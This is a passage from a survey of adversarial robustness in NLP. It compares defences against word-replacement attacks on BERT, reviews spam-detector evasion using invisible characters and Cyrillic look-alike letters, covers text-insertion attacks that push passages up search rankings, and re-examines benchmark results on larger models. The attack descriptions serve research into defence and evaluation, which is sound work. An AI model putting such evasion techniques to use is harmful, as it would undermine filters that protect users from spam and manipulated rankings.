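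Invalid edits could also make this training harmful, because the retrained model would learn to label a review of a "baffling" film with a "sappy motorbike" as favourable. Adding TextFooler's 7,382 examples to the training data for the film sentences slightly lowered accuracy on unedited text, while adding the 825 from the version with stricter limits slightly raised it.

### Comparing defences under the same attacks

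Researchers have proposed many other defences, usually testing each one against a different attack with different limits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared ten of them and one of their own on AG News and IMDB, using BERT for all of them. The attacks could replace at most 30% of the words in a news text or 10% in a film review, and make at most 50 queries per word of text.

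Several of the defences alter the vectors that represent words instead of the words themselves. For each training example, the procedure looks for a small change $\delta$ to the vectors $X$ that makes the model's loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

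The method finds $\delta$ by taking several steps of length $\alpha$ in the direction that most increases the loss. If $\delta$ becomes longer than $\epsilon$, the method shrinks it back to that length. It doesn't need a list of synonyms, and the altered vectors don't have to correspond to real words.

FreeLB, an existing method of this type, usually sets $\epsilon$ very low. Li and colleagues created FreeLB++ by removing this limit, so that the change could be up to about $t\alpha$ long after $t$ steps, and increasing the number of steps. The table compares FreeLB++ with four of the published defences. SAFER and RanMASK make many randomly altered copies of a text and average the model's scores over them. The first column shows percentage accuracy without an attack, and the others show it under attack.

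| Defence | AG News, no attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Edited texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
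| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

All five defences helped against all three attacks on both datasets, whereas the debiasing methods did less well across different challenge sets. Most also caused little or no loss of accuracy on unedited texts. However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the attack. Adding edited texts doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News but raised it by less than two points under BERT-Attack on IMDB.

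FreeLB++ had the best score in five of the six comparisons under attack. In the other, BERT-Attack on AG News, it came seventh of the 11 defences, slightly behind ordinary FreeLB. This may be because BERT-Attack chooses replacements differently, by masking a word and taking BERT's suggestions for the gap, which fit the context but need not be synonyms of the original. "Good" and "bad" fit many of the same gaps, so some of these edits may also change the right answer. In a separate experiment with FreeLB on AG News, removing the limit on $\delta$ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, while accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 43.6% to 42.5%.

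The comparison may also favour FreeLB++. Li and colleagues took the other defences' settings from the original papers, but studied how the number of steps in their own method affected its results against the same three attacks.

### Defences that hide information

TextFooler relies on the model's probabilities to measure whether a replacement brings the attack closer to success. A defence can therefore defeat the attack by making the probabilities uninformative. SAFER and RanMASK can do this by labelling altered copies of a text and counting the votes for each label, instead of averaging the copies' scores. The vote is often almost unanimous, so replacing a word rarely changes the count, and the attack stops without succeeding.

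Under TextFooler, a version of RanMASK that alters only 5% of the words was 21.5% accurate with averaging, barely above the 19.1% for undefended BERT, and 68.6% accurate with voting. Switching from averaging to voting raised SAFER's accuracy from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute these improvements to voting making the attack's search harder, not to better classification of edited texts, and recommend averaging when comparing defences. Voting might still protect a deployed system, but only until someone finds a good attack that works from the system's answers alone.

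The number of queries an attacker can make matters for the same reason. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, allow their attacks up to 512 steps with 256 candidates at each, or about 131,000 candidates. They find that a smaller budget can make robustness seem misleadingly strong. Li and colleagues set a limit of 2,200 queries for an average AG News text of 44 words. The accuracies they report under attack could well be lower if the attacker could make more queries.

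### Does protection carry over to unseen attacks?

Some defences train the model on a particular list of synonyms. In earlier papers, the attacker often used the same list, which helped the defender but was unrealistic. Li and colleagues gave the attacker and defender different lists, then measured how much sharing a list would help the defender. The table shows accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack, where undefended BERT scores 19.1%.

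| Defence | Different lists | Same list | Share of gain lost with different lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 54% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 63% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 54% |

All three defences lost more than half of their gain, even though the attack was the same in both cases and the word lists overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms. Changing the kind of edit could reduce the gain more than changing the word list did.

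In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this with spam detectors for text messages. Some of their attacks make visible changes to typical spam words, such as adding a space, swapping two letters or substituting a similar word. Others change only the underlying character codes, by inserting invisible characters or replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The researchers trained detectors on some kinds of edit and tested them on others.

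Robustness carried over almost completely to new edits of a similar type but dropped sharply for edits to the character codes, especially look-alike letters. Tokenisation may explain the difference. A mistyped word still consists of Latin letters, so the model may recognise its pieces, but a Cyrillic letter can turn the same word into a sequence of tokens that hardly ever occurs in English.

These attacks also avoid the problem of validity, because the reader sees the same message as before. Salman and colleagues sent edited messages between real phones and found that the invisible characters and look-alike letters survived delivery, but a third trick, which reverses the displayed order of characters, did not. However, they took the messages for adversarial training from the test set, so the detectors may have been trained on edited versions of some of the messages used to test them. This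 could inflate the scores, particularly for similar edits.

Flagging a message if any one of several detectors classified it as spam improved robustness to both visible and invisible edits. It also raised the number of false alarms, so Salman and colleagues recommend different rules for different kinds of traffic. A false alarm on a message from a bank, for example, does more harm than one on an advertisement.

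Tamber and colleagues examined a bigger change of mechanism, from replacing words to inserting text. They studied models that score texts instead of assigning labels, such as those that rank search results or rate the answers of chatbots. One attack adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score rises. Another copies the user's search query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage then ranks first. There is little doubt about the right answer in either case, since adding an unrelated sentence shouldn't make a passage more relevant. (Their word-replacement attacks are less clear-cut, because hundreds of edits could turn an irrelevant passage into a relevant one.)

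They trained models against character edits, word replacements, changes to word vectors and insertions. For most of these, whenever an altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$, the training adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the scores. They conclude that robustness to replaced words or altered vectors does not adequately protect a model against inserted text. Yang and colleagues' experiment with BERT-large is consistent with this, since training on altered word vectors did little to protect the model against AddSent's inserted distractors.

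Training a model to treat "film" and "movie" alike does not necessarily teach it to ignore an irrelevant sentence. Tamber and colleagues found that combining several kinds of adversarial training was the most effective remedy. It made models more robust than single methods did and also improved performance on ordinary inputs. But the combination included character edits, word replacements and insertions, so it covered nearly all the kinds of attack in their tests. The main exception was an attack that, like BERT-Attack, uses a language model to suggest replacement words, and the training already included other word replacements.

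## Old tests repeated on larger models

Most of the failures described so far occurred in BERT or in models released within a year or two of it, but other researchers have often cited them as failures of language models in general. Bowman (2021) objects in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that stronger models already existed and that few people had tested them. Later work repeated many of the old tests on larger models. Some have become easy, but models with a hundred times as many parameters as BERT-base still fail others.

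### The case against underclaiming

Bowman calls it underclaiming when research papers make current systems sound less capable than they are. His main example is Jia and Liang's test with distractor sentences. Jia and Liang tested models that predate BERT, yet papers from 2020 cite their results as evidence about current systems. Bowman compares the best of the 2017 models with two pretrained ones.

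| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by about half on both altered tests.

Part of the problem is that analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten papers about pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Anyone who reviews the literature will compare the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of older ones. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%. DeBERTa runs with nearly the same code as BERT, so Bowman thinks many of these papers could easily have included it.

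He makes a similar complaint about tests like ANLI, which consist of one model's errors. Some papers cite low ANLI scores as proof that language models ignore negation. But people often disagree about NLI labels, so one could build a test entirely from examples on which a careful annotator disagrees with the majority. That annotator would score 0%, but the score would not measure how well the annotator can read.

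Bowman worries most about the consequences of underclaiming. A company that can see its system works has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems.

He accepts that hype is also a problem, and that researchers can have good reasons to study an older model, such as confirming an effect others have reported. He doesn't discuss two weaknesses in his argument.

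The first is that the scores in his table may not be comparable. The later ones come from Zhou and colleagues, who gave BERT-base 64 on AddSent, while Yeh and Chen gave it 51. With Yeh and Chen's figure, the shortfall fell by only a fifth from ReasoNet to BERT-base. A note in the appendix to the robustness study by Gupta and colleagues suggests a possible reason for the difference. The public AddSent file contains 1,000 unaltered examples alongside 2,560 altered ones, so averaging over the whole file inflates the score.

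The second is that some failures come from the training data, and a newer model trained on the same data may well repeat them. For instance, RoBERTa-large did hardly any better than BERT-base on PAWS when Tu and colleagues trained both on QQP. Bowman is right that nobody should assume a new model shares an old model's weakness, but it is also wrong to assume the weakness is gone.

### 101 pairs of training and test data

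Gupta and colleagues ran an experiment that directly addresses this dispute. They went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected the combinations of training and test data used to study robustness. They kept 13 training datasets that appeared in at least four papers, which left 101 combinations. They then fine-tuned 19 models, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, on each training dataset. Most scores are averages over three runs, but the largest models had only one.

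The models come from five families. RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 are BERT-style models. GPT-2 and OPT read text from left to right and predict the next word. T5 has one network that reads the input and another that writes the answer, and its pretraining included labelled tasks as well as plain text.

The researchers count a combination as largely solved if some model scores above 90% on the test from its own source and at most three points lower on the other test. Fourteen combinations meet this standard. Most involve judging whether a review is favourable, and in most of them a small model is enough. The table gives examples of successes and failures, using the model with the smallest drop in each case.

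| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Own test | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Amazon reviews | RoBERTa-large | 92.4 | 94.9 |
| MNLI | SNLI | T5-11B | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| SNLI | MNLI, matched half | T5-3B | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| QQP | Paraphrases from Twitter | OPT-125M | 88.8 | 85.6 |
| SNLI | Inference about dialogue | T5-large | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| SQuAD | Natural Questions | OPT-6.7B | 91.8 | 65.6 |
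| QQP | PAWS, Quora pairs | T5-11B | 92.1 | 50.8 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that all the combinations for reading comprehension, and nearly all those for paraphrase identification and claim verification, remain unsolved. These failures differ greatly in size. Two of them, from SNLI to MNLI and from QQP to Twitter, miss the three-point limit by less than a third of a point. In claim verification, where a model checks a statement against evidence, a 13-billion-parameter OPT model lost four points on one altered version of its dataset and gained one on another. Its main weakness was its low score on the original dataset, 79%.

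The drop in score also reflects both the mismatch between training and test data and the difficulty of the new test. OPT-6.7B, trained on SQuAD, scored 26 points lower on Natural Questions than on SQuAD. But a copy trained on Natural Questions scored only 80.4 there, so about 11 of the 26 points reflect a harder test, and the other 15 come from having trained on SQuAD. A model can also have a small drop because it does badly on both tests. OPT-125M had the smallest drop from MNLI to the subsequence part of HANS, with scores of 74% and 56%.

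### HANS and PAWS with bigger models

On the challenge sets, Gupta and colleagues report the best score by any model that reached at least 85% on the test from its own source. Their summary gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which can't be right and appears to be a copy of the lexical overlap score. The best scores on the three equally large parts of HANS are 98.9% for lexical overlap, 71.2% for constituents and 70.3% for subsequences, which average 80.1%. These scores come from three different models, so any single model's average must be lower than 80.1%.

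This is still consistent with a lot of progress since BERT. The best models have nearly solved lexical overlap. Models have improved less on the other two heuristics, as also happened when Tu and colleagues added training data and when Min, McCoy and colleagues added swapped sentences.

Scores on PAWS have improved less. The best model trained on QQP gets 50.9% on the Quora pairs, about 15 points more than Tu and colleagues' BERT-base but less than it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". BERT-base reached 85% after training on PAWS pairs, so on this test, suitable training examples raised accuracy far more than a hundredfold increase in model size.

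After Gupta and colleagues removed the unaltered examples from AddSent, the best model scored 84.1 on it, about ten points below its SQuAD score. It scored almost the same on AddOneSent (85.0), although the models Jia and Liang tested scored about ten points lower on AddSent than on AddOneSent. Gupta and colleagues therefore probably averaged the scores over all versions of a passage instead of keeping the lowest, so their AddSent score isn't directly comparable with those from 2017.

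Breaking scores down by category can reveal weaknesses that are hidden in an average. For example, "I have pets" doesn't entail "I have cats", but "I have no pets" does entail "I have no cats". In the GLUE diagnostics, the best model correctly labels only 30% of the examples that depend on this kind of reversal, compared with 94% of those with a double negation. The category is small, but with three possible labels, 30% is no better than guessing.

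### Better training data

Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B on WANLI, an NLI dataset that a language model and human workers produced together, emphasizing difficult examples. The table compares this model's score with the best score of any accurate model trained on the older datasets.

| Test | Best with older data | T5-11B with WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | 99.0 |
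| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 97.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 79.1 |
| ANLI, third round | 49.6 | 52.7 |
| SNLI pairs edited by people | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Hard SNLI examples | 85.5 | 74.1 |
| Hard MNLI examples, matched half | 88.4 | 79.3 |
| Simple word relations (Breaking NLI) | 97.9 | 78.3 |

The WANLI model averages 92.0% over the three parts of HANS, at least 12 points more than any of the others. Most of the gain comes from the subsequence pairs, which none of the other models handled well.

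Gupta and colleagues describe the WANLI model as more robust on several other tests because its scores there are close to its score on WANLI's own test set. But that score is only 78.3%, so the gap would be small even if the model had learned nothing useful. The WANLI model is also less accurate than the best older model on both sets of SNLI examples. This comparison favors the older models, though, because the older column gives the best result from many models for each test, and models trained on SNLI have an advantage on examples made from SNLI. The results are good evidence that better data helps with word overlap, but much weaker evidence of a general gain.

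### CheckList

CheckList works like the small tests that programmers write for each function of a program. It divides a task into capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and tests each one with simple examples. Some tests check the answer directly. Invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and directional tests change the input in a way that should alter the answer in a known way. These examples are for deciding whether two questions are duplicates.

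| Type of test | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Is Hannah engaged to Isabella?" / "Is Isabella engaged to Hannah?" | Answer "duplicate" |
| Direct | "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?" / "Is Adam beating Elizabeth?" | Answer "not duplicate" |
| Invariance | Change $100 to $103 in both questions | Keep the same answer |
| Directional | Change "Hillary Clinton" to "Diana Clinton" in one of two duplicates | Switch to "not duplicate" |

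A single test proves little. In the first two rows, a model that ignores word order would pass the test about engagements but fail the one about beating.

All 19 models scored roughly 89% or more on QQP, but their average accuracy on CheckList was much lower. OPT-125M averaged 51%. The next table counts results on the 53 tests for the best model in each family.

| Model | Parameters | Tests with at least 95% accuracy | Tests below 60% |
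|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 24 | 15 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 435 million | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.6 billion | 14 | 19 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | 18 | 17 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 24 | 8 |

Larger models generally did better within a family, but the type of model mattered at least as much as size. RoBERTa-large passed more tests than OPT-6.7B, which is almost 20 times larger. T5-11B had the fewest bad failures, and the newer Llama 2 13B and Tülu 2 13B did not improve on it.

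On 20 of the 53 tests, accuracy fell by at least ten points from one size of OPT to a larger one. RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 each had a drop that large on only one test, but the study included just two sizes of each, compared with six of OPT, so OPT had more chances for a drop.

No model got above 60% on seven of the tests, which must make up nearly all of T5-11B's eight failures. One of the seven, the test about Elizabeth and Adam, exposes the same weakness as PAWS. At least two of the others may be faulty. One is described as checking that becoming "less hopeful" means the same as becoming "more hopeless", but its printed example is labelled "not duplicates". If the labels are wrong, and not just the description, this test marks correct answers as wrong. According to the other's description, order doesn't matter in comparisons, but its example, whether dwarves are warmer than men or men warmer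 than dwarves, is also labelled "not duplicates". Here the label is right and the description is wrong, so the failures are probably real.

### Contrast sets

A model gets credit for a contrast set only if it answers every version of the example correctly. One passage in Gupta and colleagues' experiments reports that the two winners of a television show shared a prize of $50,000, and the question is whether the show has a prize. A hypothetical contrast set might also ask whether each winner received $50,000 and whether the winners split the money. The answers to the three questions are yes, no and yes. A model that answers "yes" whenever the passage mentions a prize gets two of the three right, but its consistency score for the set is zero.

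Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Its scores on the original questions were much higher than its consistency. Some gap is expected even without shortcuts, so changes over time are more informative. On four datasets, including film reviews, Flan-T5 was far more consistent than the models Gardner and colleagues tested in 2020. On two others, BoolQ and DROP, it did better on the standard test without a corresponding gain in consistency.

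Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering did not raise consistency on any dataset. Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer helped on only two. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Tülu 2 were less consistent on average than Flan-T5, but Flan-T5 had trained on data for all but one of the tasks. The study did not run smaller versions of Flan-T5 on the contrast sets, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of the extra training.

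### Prompted models

A model that answers from a prompt doesn't need fine-tuning on MNLI, so it doesn't necessarily learn MNLI's shortcuts. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o the HANS pairs with instructions but no examples. It scored 82%, compared with 52% for their fine-tuned BERT-base. McCoy and colleagues' online workers scored 76% on HANS, and their linguists scored 97%. GPT-4o also scored 91% on MNLI.

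They then gave GPT-4o each sentence along with a program-generated graph of its meaning. Accuracy on HANS rose to 87%, but accuracy on MNLI fell to 75%. The graphs magnify small differences in wording and grammar, which made the model answer "not entailed" more often. This helps on HANS, where models usually err in the other direction, but hurts accuracy on ordinary pairs. Training on swapped sentences had a similar effect on BERT, making it reject correct entailments.

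Large models have not improved equally on every kind of test. The three large models that Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned clearly outperformed DeBERTa-large on ANLI, but their results on other tests were mixed.

| Test | DeBERTa-large | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 51.4 | 56.2 | 75.8 | 56.6 |
| Implied meanings | 45.8 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 66.8 |
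| WANLI | 61.6 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| Average of five easier tests | 79.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 82.5 |

The large models are much better at recognising what a sentence implies without stating it, but they are no better than DeBERTa-large on WANLI, and their lead on the easier tests is at most three points. Stacey and colleagues conclude that BERT-style models are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. That seems reasonable for studying what the best models can do, but tests of BERT-style models still matter to anyone who plans to use one.

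All of these language models date from 2024 or early 2025, and far stronger ones had replaced them by October 2026. GPT-4o's 82% on HANS is therefore better read as a result from that period than as the limit of what language models can do.

### Better reading or remembered answers?

HANS and PAWS have been public since 2019, labels included, so a model may have met their examples in pretraining. A rough calculation helps to judge how much this could matter for GPT-4o. Suppose it remembers the correct label for a share $m$ of the HANS pairs and has accuracy $a$ on the rest. Its score is then

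$$m + (1-m)\,a = 0.82.$$

If the model has memorized a fifth of the pairs, its accuracy on the others is 77.5%, only slightly lower than its overall score. If it only guessed on the others, so that $a$ was 50%, it would need to have memorized 64% of the pairs to reach that score. That is about 19,000 nearly identical sentences about doctors, lawyers and actors, which is hard to believe.

Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only the graphs, without the sentences, and it scored 70% on HANS. This makes pure recall even less likely, because the graphs contain most of the same words but in a form that the public dataset doesn't use. However, the graphs also mark who did what to whom, so the model has less to work out itself.

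A model trained on the many papers explaining that "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor" may have learned to recognise this type of question, not just individual answers. A program generated HANS, so researchers can easily make new pairs with other nouns and verbs. Testing with these pairs would rule out memory of specific sentences, but ruling out familiarity with the templates would also require new sentence structures.

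Another option is to choose a model with less exposure. Gupta and colleagues picked Mistral 7B partly because the published description of its instruction data doesn't list the standard NLP training sets. With eight examples in the prompt, it scored 56% on HANS and 57% on the Quora pairs in PAWS. But it scored only about 60% on MNLI, so its low score on HANS may just mean that it was bad at the task. A fairer comparison would use two models that do equally well on ordinary examples and differ only in whether their pretraining data included the test.

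## Whether out-of-distribution test sets agree with each other

A remedy that raises a model's score on HANS is more useful if scores on other out-of-distribution tests tend to rise too. Before trying any debiasing, Liu and colleagues trained ten models on MNLI, three times each, and correlated the 30 runs' scores on every pair of challenge sets. HANS scores correlated more strongly with scores on the misleading word pairs and the swapped sentences than with scores on their other tests. They suggest this is because all three tests depend on comparing two naturally worded sentences.

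Correlations like these are weak evidence of whether a gain will transfer, because the ten models differ so much in quality. Four are older models without BERT-style pretraining, and the other six are the base and large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa.

| Average accuracy | MNLI | HANS | Hard SNLI examples | Word relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 72.7% | 52.3% | 52.7% | 52.0% |
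| Six pretrained models | 87.1% | 72.4% | 75.9% | 89.1% |

The pretrained models do better on every test, so almost any two tests will correlate across the ten models, whatever the tests measure. Within a group, the correlation can be negative. Among the older models, the two that did best on HANS, with 54% and 55%, got only 44% and 39% on word relations. The other two got about 50% on HANS and 63% on word relations.

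### Removing the effect of model quality

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model that does better on one out-of-distribution test than its in-distribution accuracy would predict also does better than predicted on another. They use partial correlation to compare results on the two tests while controlling for in-distribution accuracy.

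They begin by saving checkpoints during fine-tuning and measuring each one's accuracy on the in-distribution test and on all the others. For each out-of-distribution test $d$, they then fit a curve $f^d$ that predicts a checkpoint's score on that test from its in-distribution score. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores of checkpoint $t$:

$$e^d_t = s^d_t - f^d(s^{\text{in}}_t).$$

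Finally, they correlate the residuals for one test with those for another. This invented example has four checkpoints and uses straight lines to make the predictions.

| Checkpoint | In-distribution | Test A | Predicted A | Residual A | Test B | Predicted B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 37 | 40 | −3 |
| 2 | 70 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 53 | 48 | +5 |
| 3 | 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 55 | 56 | −1 |
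| 4 | 90 | 67 | 65 | +2 | 63 | 64 | −1 |

The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.82, since both rise during training. The products of the residuals add up to −6 − 10 + 2 − 2 = −16, and the squared residuals add up to 16 for A and 36 for B, so the partial correlation is −16/√(16 × 36), or −0.67. A checkpoint that beats its prediction on A tends to fall short of its prediction on B, which the raw correlation does not show.

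The same calculation, applied to the scores that Liu and colleagues published for their ten models, changes the picture considerably.

| Test | Correlation with HANS | Partial correlation, given MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI examples | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Misleading word pairs | 0.92 | −0.61 |
| Swapped sentences | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| Word relations | 0.84 | −0.25 |

With only ten models, none of these partial correlations is clearly different from zero. The 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Some of the negative values also come from fitting a straight line. ESIM scored 77% on MNLI but only 50% on HANS, nine points below the line, because HANS scores hardly rise above 50% until a model is fairly good. The table does show that a raw correlation of 0.9 is compatible with no agreement beyond model quality.

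### Seven models and seven other tests

Boglioni and colleagues used four sizes of OPT, from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three sizes of OLMo2, from 7 to 32 billion. Like OPT, OLMo2 reads text from left to right. They fine-tuned each model on 128, 64 or 32 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, training only small added matrices. Each input contained the premise, the hypothesis rephrased as a question, and the words "Yes or No?", so the models needed no new output layer. The researchers left out neutral pairs, which makes the task easier than ordinary NLI and raises the expected accuracy of random guessing to 50%.

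Each model was trained on one of two corpora and tested out of distribution on the other, along with HANS, ANLI, PAWS and three more standard datasets: SciTail, which comes from science exams; RTE, a general entailment test; and WNLI, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. This table compares the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

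| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT would seem to have generalised well if it were tested only on MNLI, and to have learned nothing useful if it were tested only on PAWS. Which model looks better also depends on the test. OPT leads the other model by 16 points on SciTail and trails it by 20 on PAWS, though the two are within two points of each other on SNLI.

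The partial correlations show no stable pattern either. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, so their agreement depends on the model. Agreement did not become stronger in larger models, and on average it differed little between models trained on MNLI and those trained on SNLI. Replacing the curves with straight lines made little difference.

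### Disagreement or noise?

The signs of the partial correlations could flip from model to model because the models generalise differently, but imprecise estimates would also produce such flips. Seven tests form 21 pairs, so seven models and two training sets produce 294 partial correlations at each number of training examples. There are only three runs, and the checkpoints within a run are not independent because each differs only slightly from the last.

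Suppose, as a guess, that each model's three runs provide as much information as ten independent checkpoints. Two unrelated tests would then have a partial correlation above 0.67 or below −0.67 about one time in 20, or roughly 15 times among the 294. Two tests with a true partial correlation of 0.3 in every model would still have a negative measured correlation in more than a fifth of the models.

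Scores on some of the tests also show little meaningful variation to correlate. After training on 128 examples, OPT's averages on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS are all within four points of 50%, whatever its size and training set. If a model is guessing, its scores on a test vary mostly by chance.

A correlation could also be repeatable but unrelated to reading ability. Most of the Quora pairs in PAWS are not paraphrases, so a checkpoint that starts answering "no" more often gains accuracy there and loses it on any test where most of the right answers are "yes". Boglioni and colleagues don't report how often each checkpoint gave each answer. They also pool the three runs, so their results don't show whether the correlation between two tests has the same sign in every run of the same model. Comparing the signs across runs would be the simplest way to separate noise from a lasting difference.

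The result is therefore better support for their advice to use several out-of-distribution tests than for the idea that the tests measure conflicting abilities. The distinction matters less to someone with a single test result, because both noise and real disagreement prevent a confident prediction about a second test.

It is unclear how far this applies to BERT. Ordinary fine-tuning uses all 393,000 MNLI examples, over 3,000 times as many as the largest training set here. OLMo2 13B got only 61% on MNLI even with the neutral pairs removed, so it had barely learned the task. The experiments also cover only NLI. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting whether the models had seen the tests during pretraining. The results were inconclusive in most cases, but they gave no sign that the models had memorised whole test sets.

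The evidence from BERT has fewer of these problems and supports the same conclusion. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, challenge-set scores were only loosely related to standard test scores. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 models, HANS scores were nearly unrelated to scores on the other stress tests.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, report weak agreement between tests of another ability, combining familiar words and structures in new ways. They compared how different tests rank the same models. Agreement could be as low as 0.02, even between two tests made from the same dataset. Tests can therefore rank models differently even when the models differ in quality.

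### What in-distribution accuracy predicts

This seems to conflict with a well-known result about images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy on the original test strongly predicts accuracy on new data across many image classifiers, regardless of their design, amount of training data or length of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions and for one dataset of tissue samples.

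Language models that score higher on in-distribution tests often score higher on out-of-distribution tests too. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept the training data of eight GLUE tasks and tested models on 15 datasets from other sources. Across the 19 fine-tuned models in its main table, the average GLUE score and the average out-of-distribution score have a correlation of 0.96. ELECTRA-large had the highest averages on both (89.2 and 74.6), and the smallest GPT-2 had the lowest (79.3 and 61.2).

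The rule is weaker for individual tasks. Yang and colleagues describe an extremely weak relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores on the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, and in one passage an inverse one for MRPC, which is made from news. Their published scores show a stronger relationship, with correlations of about 0.6 for MRPC and 0.7 for QQP across the 19 models. Still, models with similar in-distribution scores can differ widely out of distribution. On QQP, all the models score between 88.6 and 90.6 in-distribution, but their out-of-distribution scores range from 64.8 to 77.2.

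The shape of the relationship can also vary. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called BOSS, which has one training dataset and three out-of-distribution tests for each of five tasks. They chose tests that differed from the training data in source and meaning, and on which a model trained on that data did badly. They varied the size of the model (T5, or DeBERTa for the task of finding names in text), the length of training, the number of examples and the number of trainable parameters.

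- For judging reviews, finding names and most tests of toxic language, the out-of-distribution score rose in a straight line with the in-distribution score, but more slowly.
- For reading comprehension, it rose slowly at first and then much faster.
- For NLI, it mostly fell and then rose, in a V shape.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts such as word overlap, which don't help on the new tests, and only later learn more of the actual task. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that BERT's HANS score kept improving after its MNLI accuracy levelled off. However, the V shape is shallow in the example Yuan and colleagues highlight, where accuracy on ANLI stays between roughly 28% and 38%, and guessing gives 33%.

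In one case, the relationship was negative throughout. Models that were better at recognising toxic comments did worse on comments that an attack had altered with typing errors and distracting sentences. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show more generally, in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, that noisy training data, combined with irrelevant features that a model can use to fit it, can be enough to make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises.

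### Two models with the same score

In-distribution accuracy can predict most of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy between models without predicting the effect of a particular remedy. The correlation of 0.96 in GLUE-X covers models whose in-distribution averages differ by up to ten points. It also uses averages over many tests, so a model's unexpected gain on one can cancel an unexpected loss on another. Partial correlation removes the variation that in-distribution accuracy predicts and measures the correlation in what remains.

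T5-base and ELECTRA-base show how much can be left. Both average 85.92 on GLUE.

| Training data | T5-base, out-of-distribution | ELECTRA-base, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| RTE | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| QQP | 73.2 | 66.6 |
| MRPC | 70.9 | 59.5 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 70.1 | 67.8 |

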